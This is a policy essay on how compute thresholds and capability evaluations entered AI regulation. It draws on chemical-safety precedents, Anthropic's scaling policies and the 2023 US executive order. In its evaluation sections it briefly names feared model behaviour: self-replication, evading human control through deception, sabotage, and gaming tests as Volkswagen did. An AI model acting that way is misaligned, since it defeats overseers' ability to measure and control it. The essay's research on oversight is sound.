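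CSB's *Improving Reactive Hazard Management* (2002) identified 167 serious incidents between January 1980 and June 2001, 48 of which killed a total of 108 people. The OSHA standard did not cover the chemicals involved in 50% of the incidents. It covered them in 30%, and the Board could not tell in the other 20%. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had a parallel programme to protect the public, but its list omitted the chemicals involved in 60% of the incidents and included no substance on the basis of its reactivity.

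These percentages are approximate. The Board checked whether the standard listed a chemical, but its data rarely showed whether there was enough of it to reach the threshold. The standard probably covered fewer accidents than the percentages suggest, since some listed chemicals may have been present in quantities too small for it to apply. The Board also included accidents from before 1992, when the standard did not exist.

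Only about 10% of the incidents involved chemicals that the fire association had rated 3 or 4. Labour unions had asked OSHA to add chemicals rated 1 and 2, but by the Board's count that would still have covered fewer than half of the incidents. A longer list could not solve the problem, because reactivity often depends on more than a single chemical. About 36% of incidents involved chemicals that were incompatible with each other, and another 35% were runaway reactions, in which heat speeds up a reaction that then produces more heat. Whether that happens depends on temperature, pressure, quantity and impurities.

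The Board recommended that OSHA extend the standard to dangerous combinations and process conditions, using "objective criteria". It did not insist on tests. Its suggestions included a company's industry and the history of accidents, along with the heat that a reaction releases. The study also described some ways in which the extension could work:

- OSHA could define a class of highly reactive substances, for example those releasing more than 100 calories per gram. That is enough to heat a typical organic liquid by roughly 200 °C if no heat escapes.
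- Experts could analyse each process, and the standard would apply if they found that a catastrophe was possible.

The second option is very close to an evaluation-based coverage trigger, but for a chemical process instead of an AI model. It would have had the same weakness, because the outcome depends on how skilled the experts are and how thoroughly they look.

New Jersey was considering a rule that combined a test with a quantity. It would apply to processes with a heat of reaction of 100 calories per gram if they held enough material to produce a pressure wave of 2.3 pounds per square inch at 100 metres. The rule would create what is called a rebuttable presumption in AI laws, because a company could escape regulation by showing that its material could not explode in this way.

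### Why OSHA did not change the standard

OSHA put reactive chemicals on its regulatory agenda under President Clinton but withdrew them under President Bush in December 2001, ten months before the Board published its study. After the study came out, OSHA's head, John Henshaw, said the agency would concentrate on guidance, according to *Reactive Chemical Hazards*, an article in the trade magazine EHS Today. For hazards outside the standard, OSHA would rely on the general duty clause, which requires employers to keep workplaces free of recognised hazards that could kill or seriously injure workers.

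The clause was a poor substitute. To use it, OSHA must show that the employer or its industry recognised the hazard, often by citing a published industry standard. OSHA had told the Board that it knew of no such standard for managing reactive hazards.

In February 2004 the Board formally rated OSHA's response unacceptable, the first time it had done so for that agency. An official of the American Chemistry Council, an industry group, said she saw no consensus on how to regulate, according to EHS Today's *Safety Board Calls OSHA's Inaction on Reactives Unacceptable*. Board member Gerald Poje replied that New Jersey had regulated without one. The chemical industry had made a similar case in 1996, when it told OSHA that every alternative would be technically difficult and expensive, bring little benefit, and put much of the cost on small firms.

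An agency kept a list that missed half of the known accidents, even though an official study had explained why it missed them and laboratory methods could have filled part of the gap. This is the best evidence that the industrial safety tradition resists test-based triggers. EPA's response to the Board gives some support to the same reading. EPA said it lacked the technical information to develop criteria for reactive substances, although it had found well-defined criteria for toxicity and flammability.

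But OSHA did not lengthen its list either, which would have been an ordinary input-based reform. According to CSB's *Recommendation Status Change Summary*, OSHA also declined in November 2003 to start a programme for recording reactive incidents, which would have imposed no trigger. It did begin collecting such data about a decade later. OSHA turned down a longer list, a new test and a database within a few years, so it was probably reluctant to regulate more, whatever the method. The timing also suggests this, since OSHA dropped the subject before it received a recommendation.

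The Board's findings also weaken the case for more testing. Published literature already described the hazard in over 90% of the incidents. Only one of the 37 incidents for which the Board had information on causes involved a previously unknown hazard. Companies mostly needed to look up what chemists already knew and apply it to their own processes. A developer with a new AI model usually has no such literature and must test the model to learn what it can do.

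The American standard still has the same gap. In December 2020 a dryer exploded at the Optima Belle plant in West Virginia during work on a chlorine compound, killing one employee. The Board reissued its recommendation in July 2023, and its *Recommendation Status Change Summary* (2023) added a list of standard laboratory methods. One of them, differential scanning calorimetry, measures the heat that a small sample gives off as it is warmed. *OSHA Regulatory Agenda 2026*, a summary by the law firm Orr & Reno, lists the revision of the process safety standard as a long-term project, meaning that OSHA expects to take no action on it within twelve months.

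### REACH: tonnage first, then tests

Europe's main chemicals law gives tests a much larger role. *Regulation (EC) No 1907/2006* (2006), known as REACH (registration, evaluation, authorisation and restriction of chemicals), applies to substances as products, while Seveso applies to the sites that hold them. Under Article 5, headed "No data, no market", a company must register a substance before making or selling it in the EU, with some exceptions.

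Each manufacturer or importer must register a substance once it makes or imports at least one tonne a year, and must find out more about it as that amount increases. The thresholds below come from reachonline.eu's copy of *Article 12*, and the right-hand column gives examples of the tests.

| Tonnes a year | What the company must supply | Typical tests |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Basic information | Mutations in bacteria, harm to water fleas |
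| 10 | The above and a second set of studies | A 28-day study in rats, harm to fish |
| 100 | The above and proposals for longer studies | A 90-day study, harm to unborn animals, build-up in fish |
| 1,000 | The above and proposals for the most demanding studies | Effects on reproduction and sometimes cancer |

Suppose a company makes 8 tonnes a year of a new industrial additive. It registers the substance and supplies the basic information. If production later reaches 120 tonnes a year, the company must immediately tell the European Chemicals Agency what further information it needs, carry out the second set of studies and propose the longer ones. The agency examines the proposals before any longer animal studies begin, partly to prevent unnecessary tests. It can also check whether the finished dossier complies with the law, and national authorities can investigate a substance that worries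 them and ask for more data.

The studies show that fish accumulate the additive to 6,000 times its concentration in the water, and that its half-life in fresh water is 70 days. Under REACH's numerical criteria, a substance is very bioaccumulative above 5,000 times and very persistent in fresh water if its half-life is more than 60 days. The additive meets both criteria, so officials can now propose it as a substance of very high concern.

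The authorities then have two main options. They can make the substance subject to *authorisation*, which means that nobody may use it after a set date without the European Commission's permission. A company generally gets permission if it can control the risks adequately, or if the social and economic benefits justify the use and no suitable alternative exists. Only the second ground is available for a substance this persistent. The authorities can also impose a *restriction*, which bans or limits particular uses regardless of the manufacturer.

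Under REACH, tonnage determines which substances are covered, and test results are central to deciding what action follows. Heim and Koessler proposed essentially the same structure for AI, with compute as a first filter before evaluations. The EU adopted REACH in December 2006, so its design did not come from the AI safety community.

The reasons for the first stage differ between REACH and compute thresholds. According to the preamble to *Regulation (EC) No 1907/2006* (EUR-Lex, 2006), the volume of a substance indicates how much people and the environment may be exposed to it. The volume threshold is also meant to spare small producers a burden they could not bear. Making more of a chemical does not make it more toxic per gram, whereas training compute is supposed to indicate the dangerous ability itself. REACH is therefore a precedent for the two-stage structure, but it does not show that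 compute is a good first filter.

A tonnage filter can miss a persistent substance. If the company had stayed at 8 tonnes, it would not have had to do the fish study, even though the additive would have been just as persistent. Regulators accepted that gap to keep costs down. Even some basic toxicity tests are compulsory only for prioritised substances between 1 and 10 tonnes.

REACH clearly contains the idea of tying restrictions to tested danger, and the repertoire claim is about whether the tradition had that idea. A bad result under REACH doesn't automatically ban anything, since officials must propose a measure, committees give opinions, and the Commission weighs costs and alternatives. This makes REACH less mechanical than a policy under which a developer may not release a model that scores above a fixed level. REACH could be classed as product regulation rather than industrial safety,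 but the two are closely connected. Test results under REACH can change a substance's Seveso category, and in 2023 the Board recommended that OSHA treat REACH dossiers as a source of data for American plants.

### Safety cases

Some industrial safety rules rely mainly on a *safety case* rather than a quantity or a test score. The operator must give the regulator a reasoned argument, with evidence, that the installation is safe enough to run. The Chemical Safety Board's 2002 study traces the concept to the first Seveso Directive and the British regulations of 1984 that implemented it. Those rules applied to plants on land, and a list of chemicals and quantities still determined which plants they covered.

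On 6 July 1988, explosions and fire destroyed Piper Alpha, an oil and gas platform in the British North Sea, and killed 167 people. Lord Cullen, a Scottish judge, led the public inquiry and recommended in 1990 that every offshore operator be required to submit a safety case. Under regulations made in 1992, an operator had to identify the hazards that could cause a major accident and show that it had reduced the risks as far as was reasonably practicable. It could not run the installation until the Health and Safety Executive, the British safety regulator, had accepted its safety case.

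The offshore rules applied to certain kinds of installation, and permission to operate depended on the argument in the safety case. Test results could support that argument, but no score settled the matter in advance. This approach suits hazards that depend on interactions among many parts, as with reactive chemicals. But the regulator needs staff who can tell a good argument from a bad one, whereas a list of chemicals and weights takes much less expertise to enforce. The Board raised the need for skilled staff when it considered safety cases for American plants. It added that safety cases belong to a licensing system, and workplace safety in the United States is not a condition for getting a licence.

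### What remains of the repertoire claim

Industrial safety regulators use tests and safety cases as well as quantity thresholds. Tests appear in Seveso's fertiliser rules, the American standard's flash points and the whole second stage of REACH. But when regulators decide which sites or companies a rule covers, they usually count tonnes or pounds, even where a test has determined the threshold. They use tests and arguments mainly to decide what those already covered must do.

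Reactive chemicals may be the closest precedent for AI models. Toxicity is a fairly stable property of a substance, but the danger of a reactive chemical depends on what a plant does with it. An AI model's abilities likewise depend on the tools, prompts and further training that people add. OSHA and EPA both struggled to write a trigger for this kind of hazard. New Jersey adopted one, which suggests that the chemical safety tradition made evaluation-based triggers slow and contentious for regulators to adopt, but not impossible.

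## What the AI safety community proposed and companies adopted

Chemists already had standard ways to measure the heat of a reaction when New Jersey considered a test-based rule for reactive chemicals, but at the start of 2023 there was no comparable test for whether a language model could help cause a catastrophe. People in the AI safety community built the first such tests, and by May 2024 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all published policies that tied their handling of a model to the results. Several of the same people were also recommending compute thresholds.

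### The tests of GPT-4

Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it gave early versions to ARC Evals, a team at the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit founded by former OpenAI researcher Paul Christiano. The team tested whether GPT-4 could *replicate autonomously*, meaning get money and computing power, copy itself onto new machines and keep running there without human help. The *GPT-4 System Card*, OpenAI's safety document for the model, called this risk speculative. ARC Evals found the versions it tried ineffective at the task.

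That was weak evidence about the product OpenAI later sold, because OpenAI had not let the team fine-tune the model, and the final version could handle longer inputs and was better at solving some problems. OpenAI also had not announced a score at which it would delay the release, so the capability evaluation had no threshold that could act as a trigger.

The team had also tested Anthropic's Claude, and published its own account of both tests in *Update on ARC's recent eval efforts* (2023), three days after GPT-4 came out. The team later became a separate organisation called METR. METR said it did this work because it believed a company should not decide alone whether to release a model that might cause a global catastrophe.

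*Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023) described the team's method in more detail. The team gave language models tools to act on a computer and set them twelve tasks, from finding a password in a file system to running a targeted phishing attack. The models completed only the easiest tasks.

### Linking tests to decisions

*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar et al., 2023), published two months after GPT-4's release, set out what should happen after a worrying evaluation result. Its 21 authors included staff of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and the Alignment Research Center. The paper distinguished tests of what a model can do from tests of what it is inclined to do, and listed nine dangerous capabilities, including cyberattacks, deception, help with weapons and the self-copying that ARC Evals had looked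 for. It said developers should treat a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming it was misused or pursued harmful goals of its own.

The paper recommended that developers delay or pause a training run if the results were sufficiently concerning, and use the results when deciding whether to release the model and with what protections. It advised policymakers to require outside audits and to write these evaluations into the regulation of AI deployment, so that models posing extreme risks stay off the market. It did not propose a pass mark for any of the nine capabilities.

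In one of the community's founding papers on testing before release, Shevlane and colleagues pointed out that safety rules for food, drugs, airliners and cars already depend on tools for assessing new products. They also warned that developers might train models to pass the tests, and compared this to the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which cars behaved differently under test conditions. A regulator could have found the same precedents without help, which counts against the word "never" in the origin claim. But the dates suggest that the community was the first to apply them to catastrophic risks from AI models.

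### How Anthropic's first policy worked

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on 19 September 2023. In *Dario Amodei’s prepared remarks from the AI Safety Summit* (2023), Anthropic's chief executive credited the Alignment Research Center with first suggesting such policies and said Anthropic was the first major AI company to publish one. Anthropic (2023) thanked ARC Evals for substantial advice but did not trace the idea to the AI safety community alone, saying that its commitments also followed the spirit of emerging government proposals in Britain, the EU and the United States.

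Anthropic based the policy's structure on the four biosafety levels that American laboratories use for handling dangerous organisms, with stricter precautions at each level. It defined AI safety levels in the same way and placed Claude 2, its model at the time, at level 2. The company acknowledged that, unlike the highest biosafety levels, which cover existing pathogens, the higher AI levels covered models that nobody had built. So it defined only levels 2 and 3 and promised to define level 4 before it trained a level 3 model.

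A model could reach level 3 in two ways. It could substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines and textbooks, a threshold Anthropic did not quantify. Or it could show early signs of autonomous replication, which Anthropic defined as a 50% success rate on tasks it had developed in consultation with Christiano and ARC Evals. In both cases, a model counted as level 3 if further work costing less than 1% of its training could bring out the ability. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests would not keep it below the threshold, because a developer can remove the refusals for less than that.

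Suppose that a new model passes the 50% mark partway through training. The policy then required the following steps:

1. Anthropic checks whether its level 3 security is in place. This security must make it unlikely that criminals or terrorists could steal the model's weights, and expensive for a state to do so.
2. If the security is ready, training continues.
3. If it is not, Anthropic pauses training and works out whether the test was too cautious or the model really is close to level 3.
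4. If the model is close, training stays paused until the security is ready. If the model is already past the real danger level, Anthropic locks down the weights and its executives consider deleting them.
5. Before release, leading experts spend many hours trying to get dangerous help from the model with its protections switched on. Anthropic may release it only if they fail.

This is a full action trigger, because a test result creates a duty and the company must halt if the required safeguards are missing. Its weakness was that Anthropic ran the tests, judged the results and could amend the policy with its board's approval. The policy also allowed the company to loosen the restrictions in an extreme emergency, for example if a rogue state were developing AI so recklessly that a catastrophe was imminent.

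### Compute as the timetable for testing

Because a model can become more capable while evaluators are still testing it, Anthropic promised new tests after every fourfold increase in *effective compute*. It also promised tests every three months to catch improvements from fine-tuning and tools.

Effective compute is training compute adjusted for improvements in training methods. If a developer doubles the number of operations and also adopts training techniques that are twice as efficient, effective compute rises fourfold and a test is due. Anthropic planned to estimate effective compute from the model's performance, for instance from how well it predicted text it had not seen before, so this measure of training input depends partly on what the model can do.

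The company designed its tests to give a warning early, at about one-sixth of the effective compute at which it expected real danger. Say that a model would become dangerous at 6 × 10^26 FLOP of effective compute:

warning level = (6 × 10^26) ÷ 6 = 1 × 10^26

If Anthropic tests the model at 0.9 × 10^26, it sees no warning. The next test is due after a fourfold increase:

4 × (0.9 × 10^26) = 3.6 × 10^26

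This time the warning appears, and effective compute can still grow by two-thirds before the model becomes dangerous. If tests were run only after every eightfold increase, the second would have come at 7.2 × 10^26, after the model had become dangerous. This calculation depends on knowing how much effective compute separates the warning from the danger, which Anthropic later concluded nobody could say with confidence.

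OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023. The framework called for new tests after every twofold increase in effective compute, and it scored models as low, medium, high or critical in several areas of risk. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024), the company could release a model only if it scored medium or below once safeguards were in place, and could continue developing it only if it scored high or below. Google DeepMind followed in May 2024 with a Frontier Safety Framework that called for new tests after every sixfold increase in effective compute.

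Heim and Koessler report that the compute used to train leading models has grown about fourfold a year. At that rate, OpenAI's testing interval would have been six months, Anthropic's a year and Google DeepMind's about fifteen and a half months. Better methods also raise effective compute, so the actual intervals would have been shorter.

All three companies used compute and capability together before any government had a capability threshold for AI in force. They used compute to decide when to test a model and the test results to decide how to respond. REACH is similar in that the tonnage of a chemical a company makes determines which studies it must submit.

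### The Seoul commitments and the case for "if-then"

On 21 May 2024, at an international summit in Seoul, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The signatories included the main American developers, Samsung and Naver from South Korea, and the Chinese company Zhipu AI. They promised to set thresholds at which a model's risks would become intolerable without further safeguards, and to explain how they would tell whether a model had reached one. They also promised not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds. Each company could define its thresholds by capabilities, estimates of risk or something else. The commitments were voluntary, and the British government updated the text in February 2025, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a study of the companies' policies.

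Before the commitments, an official might have missed a policy on a company's website. The commitments put the basic design in a document that the British and South Korean governments endorsed, so a capability threshold written after that is poor evidence that the regulator came up with the idea independently.

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the funder Open Philanthropy, made the general case for these policies later in 2024, in a paper on "if-then commitments" for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. One of his examples concerned a model that could walk a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction. If a developer has such a model, then it must make sure that users cannot easily get that help. People who disagree about whether such a model is two years away or twenty can still agree on what to do if one appears, and the costly safeguards can wait until it does. (Karnofsky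 is married to Anthropic's president, which he disclosed, and which gives some idea of how small this circle was.)

The if-then argument appeals to governments, as it did to companies, because it requires little of them now. But it depends on someone being able to tell when the "if" condition has been met.

### What Anthropic requires now

Anthropic found this harder than it expected. In October 2024 it stopped using tests fixed in advance as the deciding factor, because they might miss new dangers or give a warning too soon. Staff instead had to make the case that a model was still far enough from a threshold. The company dropped the sixfold margin, saying the science of evaluation was too immature to support a precise figure. It also changed autonomous replication, the subject of ARC's original tests, from a trigger for stronger safeguards to a reason for closer study.

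After these changes, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described a public commitment not to train or release models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. In May 2025, the company activated its level 3 safeguards for the first time.

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and gave biology as an example of what had gone wrong (Anthropic, 2026). Its models now passed most of the quick tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. Passing them did not show that the risk was high. Anthropic had supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies ended.

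The other reason was competition. If one careful developer paused while others carried on, the company argued, the least careful would set the pace. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on 8 July, therefore separates what the company plans to do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It has four capability thresholds:

- helping people with basic technical training to make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons
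- replacing the scarce experts needed to develop new ones
- being able to carry out sabotage inside an organisation that relies heavily on the model
- automating research, at present AI research in particular

For each threshold, the industry recommendation is for developers to make a strong argument that they have contained the risk. Anthropic does not promise to meet these recommendations on its own. It must delay development or release in only two situations, both involving what it calls a highly capable model, one that crosses the threshold for automating AI research. In the first, Anthropic has such a model or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. This delay lasts only as long as Anthropic's lead. In the second, Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can show it has contained the risk, and Anthropic must then do at least as well.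 Outside these situations, the company says it would "strongly consider" a pause.

One way to cross the research threshold is for AI to double the pace of AI progress. Anthropic's illustration is again in effective compute. If developers would normally achieve a threefold increase in computing and a threefold gain in efficiency over a year, the total is ninefold. Doubling the pace means fitting two such years into one:

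9 × 9 = 81

Anthropic has, however, dropped the fourfold testing interval. It must instead publish a risk report every three to six months, and another analysis if it releases a significantly more capable model in between. An outside reviewer must examine a risk report if it covers a highly capable model and the public version leaves out important information. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside panel with no financial stake in Anthropic, can also request a review of any report.

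The 2023 policy required Anthropic to pause if a model reached level 3 before the security was ready. Under the 2026 policy, Anthropic promises to maintain its existing safeguards for a model that makes known biological weapons much easier to build, but it does not have to stop if those safeguards prove inadequate. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the Centre for the Governance of AI, also describes the original policy as a commitment to pause. A commenter in the online discussion *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* called the move from an unconditional policy to a conditional one a massive change. The 2023 text supports reading the original policy as unconditional, apart from its emergency exception.

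By 2026 few organisations had more experience with capability thresholds than Anthropic, and it had decided not to rely on test scores alone. It began moving towards written arguments in 2024, when it said it had taken inspiration from safety cases, which Britain required of offshore oil operators after the Piper Alpha disaster. An official could therefore know about capability evaluations and still have reason to prefer compute thresholds, because even people who believed in evaluations found them difficult to use.

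### The same people on compute

*Frontier AI Regulation*, a proposal by Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, appeared in July 2023, less than two months after the paper on model evaluation. Seven people co-wrote both papers: Markus Anderljung, Shahar Avin, Lewis Ho, Noam Kolt, Jade Leung, Divya Siddarth and Jess Whittlestone.

The July paper proposed that governments regulate "frontier" models, those that could have abilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety. Developers would test them for such abilities, and the assessed risk would determine whether and how to release each one, from no restrictions to no release at all. This is an evaluation-based action trigger. The proposal also needed a coverage trigger. Tests could not serve as one because the rules were meant to apply during development, so a developer had to know whether they covered a model before building it.

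In an appendix on legal definitions, Anderljung and colleagues considered several ways to define which models to regulate. The simplest was to cover any broadly capable model trained with more than a set amount of compute, "for example" 10^26 FLOP. They liked this option because it was simple and objective, and because developers plan their compute carefully and can work out the figure in advance. They also estimated that 10^26 FLOP would cost close to $100 million or more, so a company above the threshold could afford to comply, while universities and small firms would clearly be exempt.

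They saw that better methods would let developers build more capable models with the same compute. One remedy was to lower the threshold by a formula as new models did better on standard benchmarks, much as governments adjust sums of money for inflation. Another was to regulate only models likely to be more capable than any that testers had shown to be safe. This would have made coverage depend on evaluations as well. But it was hard to predict whether an unbuilt model would outperform an existing one, since a model with less compute might have better data or a better algorithm. They found none of the options fully satisfying and made no firm recommendation.

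The executive order of October 2023 uses the same figure. The paper's current text is a revision from November 2023, so the match alone does not show that the order's drafters took the number from the paper.

### Why compute came first

Research on compute as a tool of AI governance was a small field. Heim and Koessler named only four earlier works that discussed this use of compute and suggested thresholds. Lennart Heim had co-written three of them, and the fourth was *Frontier AI Regulation*, which acknowledges his comments. One of the three, a 2024 paper by Girish Sastry, Heim and others, explained why governments might prefer to regulate compute rather than data or algorithms. AI chips are physical objects that officials can detect, count and deny to a buyer, and only a few companies make them. Another, by Janet Egan and Heim, proposed that cloud companies check the identity of their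 largest customers, as banks do to prevent money laundering.

Heim and Koessler then gave the fullest argument for compute as a first filter. Besides timing, they stressed that outsiders can check how much compute was used. A company that rents out chips knows how many it supplied and for how long, so it can estimate the total without seeing the model, the data or the code. A capability evaluation requires access to the model.

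They also thought a compute threshold would be hard to evade, because a developer who trains with less compute usually gets a less capable, and therefore less risky, model. Nvidia, by contrast, could meet export limits by slowing the links on its A800 chip while keeping its full calculating speed. The argument depends on how closely compute tracks ability, which critics dispute.

Small errors in counting compute matter less than they seem to, because compute is growing fourfold a year and a 30% error is equivalent to about ten weeks of growth. A count with that much error may be good enough for deciding which companies must notify a regulator, but it would be a poor basis for banning a product.

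The authors agreed that capability evaluations, risk estimates and effective compute were better guides to danger than training compute, but harder to measure. They proposed choosing safeguards mainly based on evaluations. Heim and Koessler would let regulators require some precautions based on compute alone, provided that developers could drop any that proved unnecessary.

Leonie Koessler co-wrote this paper and, in the same year, another with Schuett and Anderljung that argued for capability thresholds. The two papers are compatible because they describe different stages of one system.

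### What a compute threshold can reveal about its origin

The AI safety community argued for both compute thresholds and capability evaluations, and often the same people supported both. The threshold in a law that covers models above 10^26 FLOP could have come from export officials, from *Frontier AI Regulation*, or from someone who knew neither source and wanted a number that developers could calculate.

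*Frontier AI Regulation* lists Kevin Wolf as an author. He is a lawyer who ran export administration at the US Commerce Department under President Obama. The paper counts feedback and workshop attendance as contributions, so his authorship does not show that he suggested the compute threshold. But it does make it harder to treat the AI safety community and export-control experts as separate sources.

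How a rule uses a compute threshold is better evidence of the tradition behind it than where the number came from. Anderljung and colleagues and Heim and Koessler proposed using compute mainly to decide which models deserved attention, and evaluations to decide on the most serious restrictions. The AI Diffusion rule restricted exports based on training compute alone. That looks much more like the export-control tradition, even if the figure of 10^26 came from the safety community through the executive order.

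## The US executive order of October 2023

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, on the safe development and use of AI, on 30 October 2023. According to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, it introduced the first compute threshold in force. The order also defined dangerous models by what they could do and required developers to report test results. It therefore offers some support both for the view that these triggers came from the export-control tradition and for the view that they came from the safety community.

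### How the definition, the numbers and the reports fit together

Section 3(k) of the order, archived as AGORA's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* (2023), defines a "dual-use foundation model". Such a model has at least tens of billions of parameters, learned from broad data and is useful in many contexts. It must also perform at a high level on tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, or be easy to modify so that it does. The order gives three examples:

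- making it substantially easier for non-experts to build or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- enabling powerful cyberattacks by finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities automatically
- evading human control through deception

A model fits the definition even if its developer has added safeguards against these uses. Anthropic's first policy had treated refusal training in much the same way a month earlier.

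On its own, this definition would have been an evaluation-based coverage trigger, and a very hard one to apply. It names no test and no score that counts as "high", and a company planning a model could not know whether the finished product would fit. Section 4.2(b) therefore told the Secretary of Commerce to set "technical conditions" for reporting, after consulting the Secretaries of State, Defense and Energy and the Director of National Intelligence. Until the Secretary did so, these interim numbers applied:

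| What the company had | Interim threshold |
|---|---|
| Most AI models | More than 10^26 operations in training |
| A model trained mainly on biological sequence data | More than 10^23 operations in training |
| A computing cluster in one data centre, with links faster than 100 gigabits per second | Peak capacity of 10^20 operations per second |

A company developing a model above the threshold had to tell the government about its training plans, who held the model's weights, and how it protected both from theft. It also had to report the results of red-team tests and what it had done in response.

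The 400-billion-parameter model from the first section was trained with 3.6 × 10^25 operations. If experts had proved that it could guide a novice through making a pathogen, it would have fit the definition, but its developer would have had nothing to report under the interim numbers, while the developer of a harmless model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations would have had to report. In practice, compute determined which models were covered, and the definition served to explain what the numbers were for. The Secretary could have changed the conditions later, and the wording did not require the new ones to be counts of operations.

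The biological threshold is a thousand times lower than the general one. About 530 of Nvidia's A100 chips could reach it in a week at peak speed. The drafters evidently thought that a given amount of computing was more dangerous when applied to genetic or protein sequences, much as the Seveso Directive sets lower tonnages for more toxic chemicals. However, the order identified these models by the type of data they were trained on, not by test results.

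A cluster at the threshold would contain roughly 100,000 H100 chips, about six times as many as Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B. Running at 40% of its peak, it would reach the threshold for models in about a month:

10^26 ÷ (0.4 × 10^20) = 2.5 × 10^6 seconds ≈ 29 days

The government would therefore have learned about any site that could train a reportable model that quickly.

The order had no evaluation-based action trigger, because no test result legally obliged a company to delay a release or add a safeguard. It did not clearly require testing either. Companies were eventually supposed to follow guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and standards. Until that guidance existed, they had to report the results of "any" red-team testing they had conducted on four subjects, so a company that had done no such testing had no results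 to report.

In a separate provision on cloud computing, the order told the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained a large model "with potential capabilities that could be used in malicious cyber-enabled activity". The interim rule defined those capabilities by compute. A model counted as having them if its training took more than 10^26 operations and its cluster had a capacity of 10^20 operations per second. The order gave customers no way to rebut this classification by testing the model, but they could have avoided it by training on a cluster half that size for about eight weeks.

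The legal basis for the cloud provision was the national emergency over malicious cyber activity, as the President told Congress in *House Document 118-75* (U.S. House of Representatives). Presidents use the same emergency powers to impose sanctions. Cloud companies can measure compute without access to a customer's model, so the choice of compute here is weak evidence of which tradition the drafters came from.

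### The voluntary commitments of July 2023

Seven companies had made voluntary commitments to the White House three months before the order. The privacy group EPIC lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI in *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies* (2023). The commitments, published by the White House as *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), contain no compute threshold. Where they mention particular models, they apply to models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", which then included GPT-4 and Claude 2.

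This was a coverage trigger based on capability, though nobody had specified how to compare two models' overall power. That ambiguity is tolerable in a promise, where each company can judge for itself, but a legal reporting duty needs a clearer boundary, which may be why the order used numerical thresholds instead.

The companies also promised to test new models internally and with outside experts. Their list of subjects closely resembles the interim list in the order:

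| Commitments, July 2023 | Order, October 2023 |
|---|---|
| Lowering barriers to biological, chemical and radiological weapons | Lowering the barrier to biological weapons for non-state actors |
| Finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities | Finding software vulnerabilities and developing exploits |
| Using tools, including control of physical systems | Using software or tools to influence real or virtual events |
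| Making copies of themselves | Self-replication or propagation |
| Societal risks, such as bias | Not on the list |

Four subjects appear in both documents in the same order, so the drafters of the executive order almost certainly worked from the commitments. It is less clear who first wrote the list. Bruce Reed, the White House deputy chief of staff, managed the policy process and called the commitments a "bridge to where we need to go", according to KTVZ's *Leading AI companies commit to outside testing of AI systems*, a news report from that July. Most of the companies already tested their models internally, and the commitments added that all of them would let outsiders test them before release.

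Self-copying is the item that most clearly suggests the safety community's influence. ARC Evals had tested OpenAI and Anthropic models for it by March 2023, and both companies signed the commitments. The influence is inferred from subject and dates, because no published record shows who proposed the item.

### RAND and the White House staff

RAND, a research body that does much of its work for American national security agencies, has the best-documented role in the order of any outside organisation. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican opponent of the order, described that role in a letter to RAND published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2024). He cited a December 2023 Politico report that RAND's senior information scientist and other staff had given the White House "substantial" written drafts, particularly for section 4, which contains the reporting duty. RAND's spokesperson described the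 work as initial recommendations for some provisions. Cruz wanted to discredit the order, and his letter is a second-hand source for Politico's findings. But he and RAND agree that it contributed, and disagree about how much.

Jeff Alstott, a senior information scientist at RAND who had worked in the White House and the intelligence community, testified to a Senate subcommittee six weeks before the order. *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies* (Alstott, 2023), his testimony, made six recommendations, including reporting of large clusters, security rules for models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and screening of synthetic DNA. All three of these subjects appear in the order in some form.

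The order matched the six recommendations less closely than Cruz suggested when he wrote that it captured them all. Alstott wanted an independent assessment of each frontier model, with tests at regular intervals during training, and said that the government could hold back insufficiently safe models until their developers fixed the problems. He compared this to the Federal Aviation Administration's review of rocket launches. The order included no comparable process. It kept Alstott's compute threshold but required developers only to report evaluation results, which he had wanted to trigger action.

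RAND is hard to assign to a single tradition. Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* (2023) records a gift of $10.5 million from Open Philanthropy, the main funder of AI safety work, in October 2023, the month of the order. RAND's president, Jason Matheny, could decide how to spend it, and he also sat on Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. But he had previously run the intelligence community's advanced research agency, where Alstott had managed programmes on AI and biosecurity. The gift is evidence of a relationship, but it can hardly have paid for the drafting, which was finished by then.

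Ben Buchanan's career also spans both traditions. According to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026), Matheny recruited him from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology to help with AI policy while Matheny worked in the White House in 2021 and 2022. Open Philanthropy provided nearly all of the centre's funding. Buchanan was one of the main designers of the controls on chip exports to China. He told the newspaper that he had followed the ethics rules and answered only to the President and senior White House staff. The documents concern his appointment and do not show who wrote any clause of the order.

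### Where 10^26 came from

The drafters have not publicly explained how they chose 10^26. Anderljung and colleagues had already used the number as an example in the July 2023 version of *Frontier AI Regulation*, so they did not add it after the order. Alstott used it in September, and the order adopted it in October.

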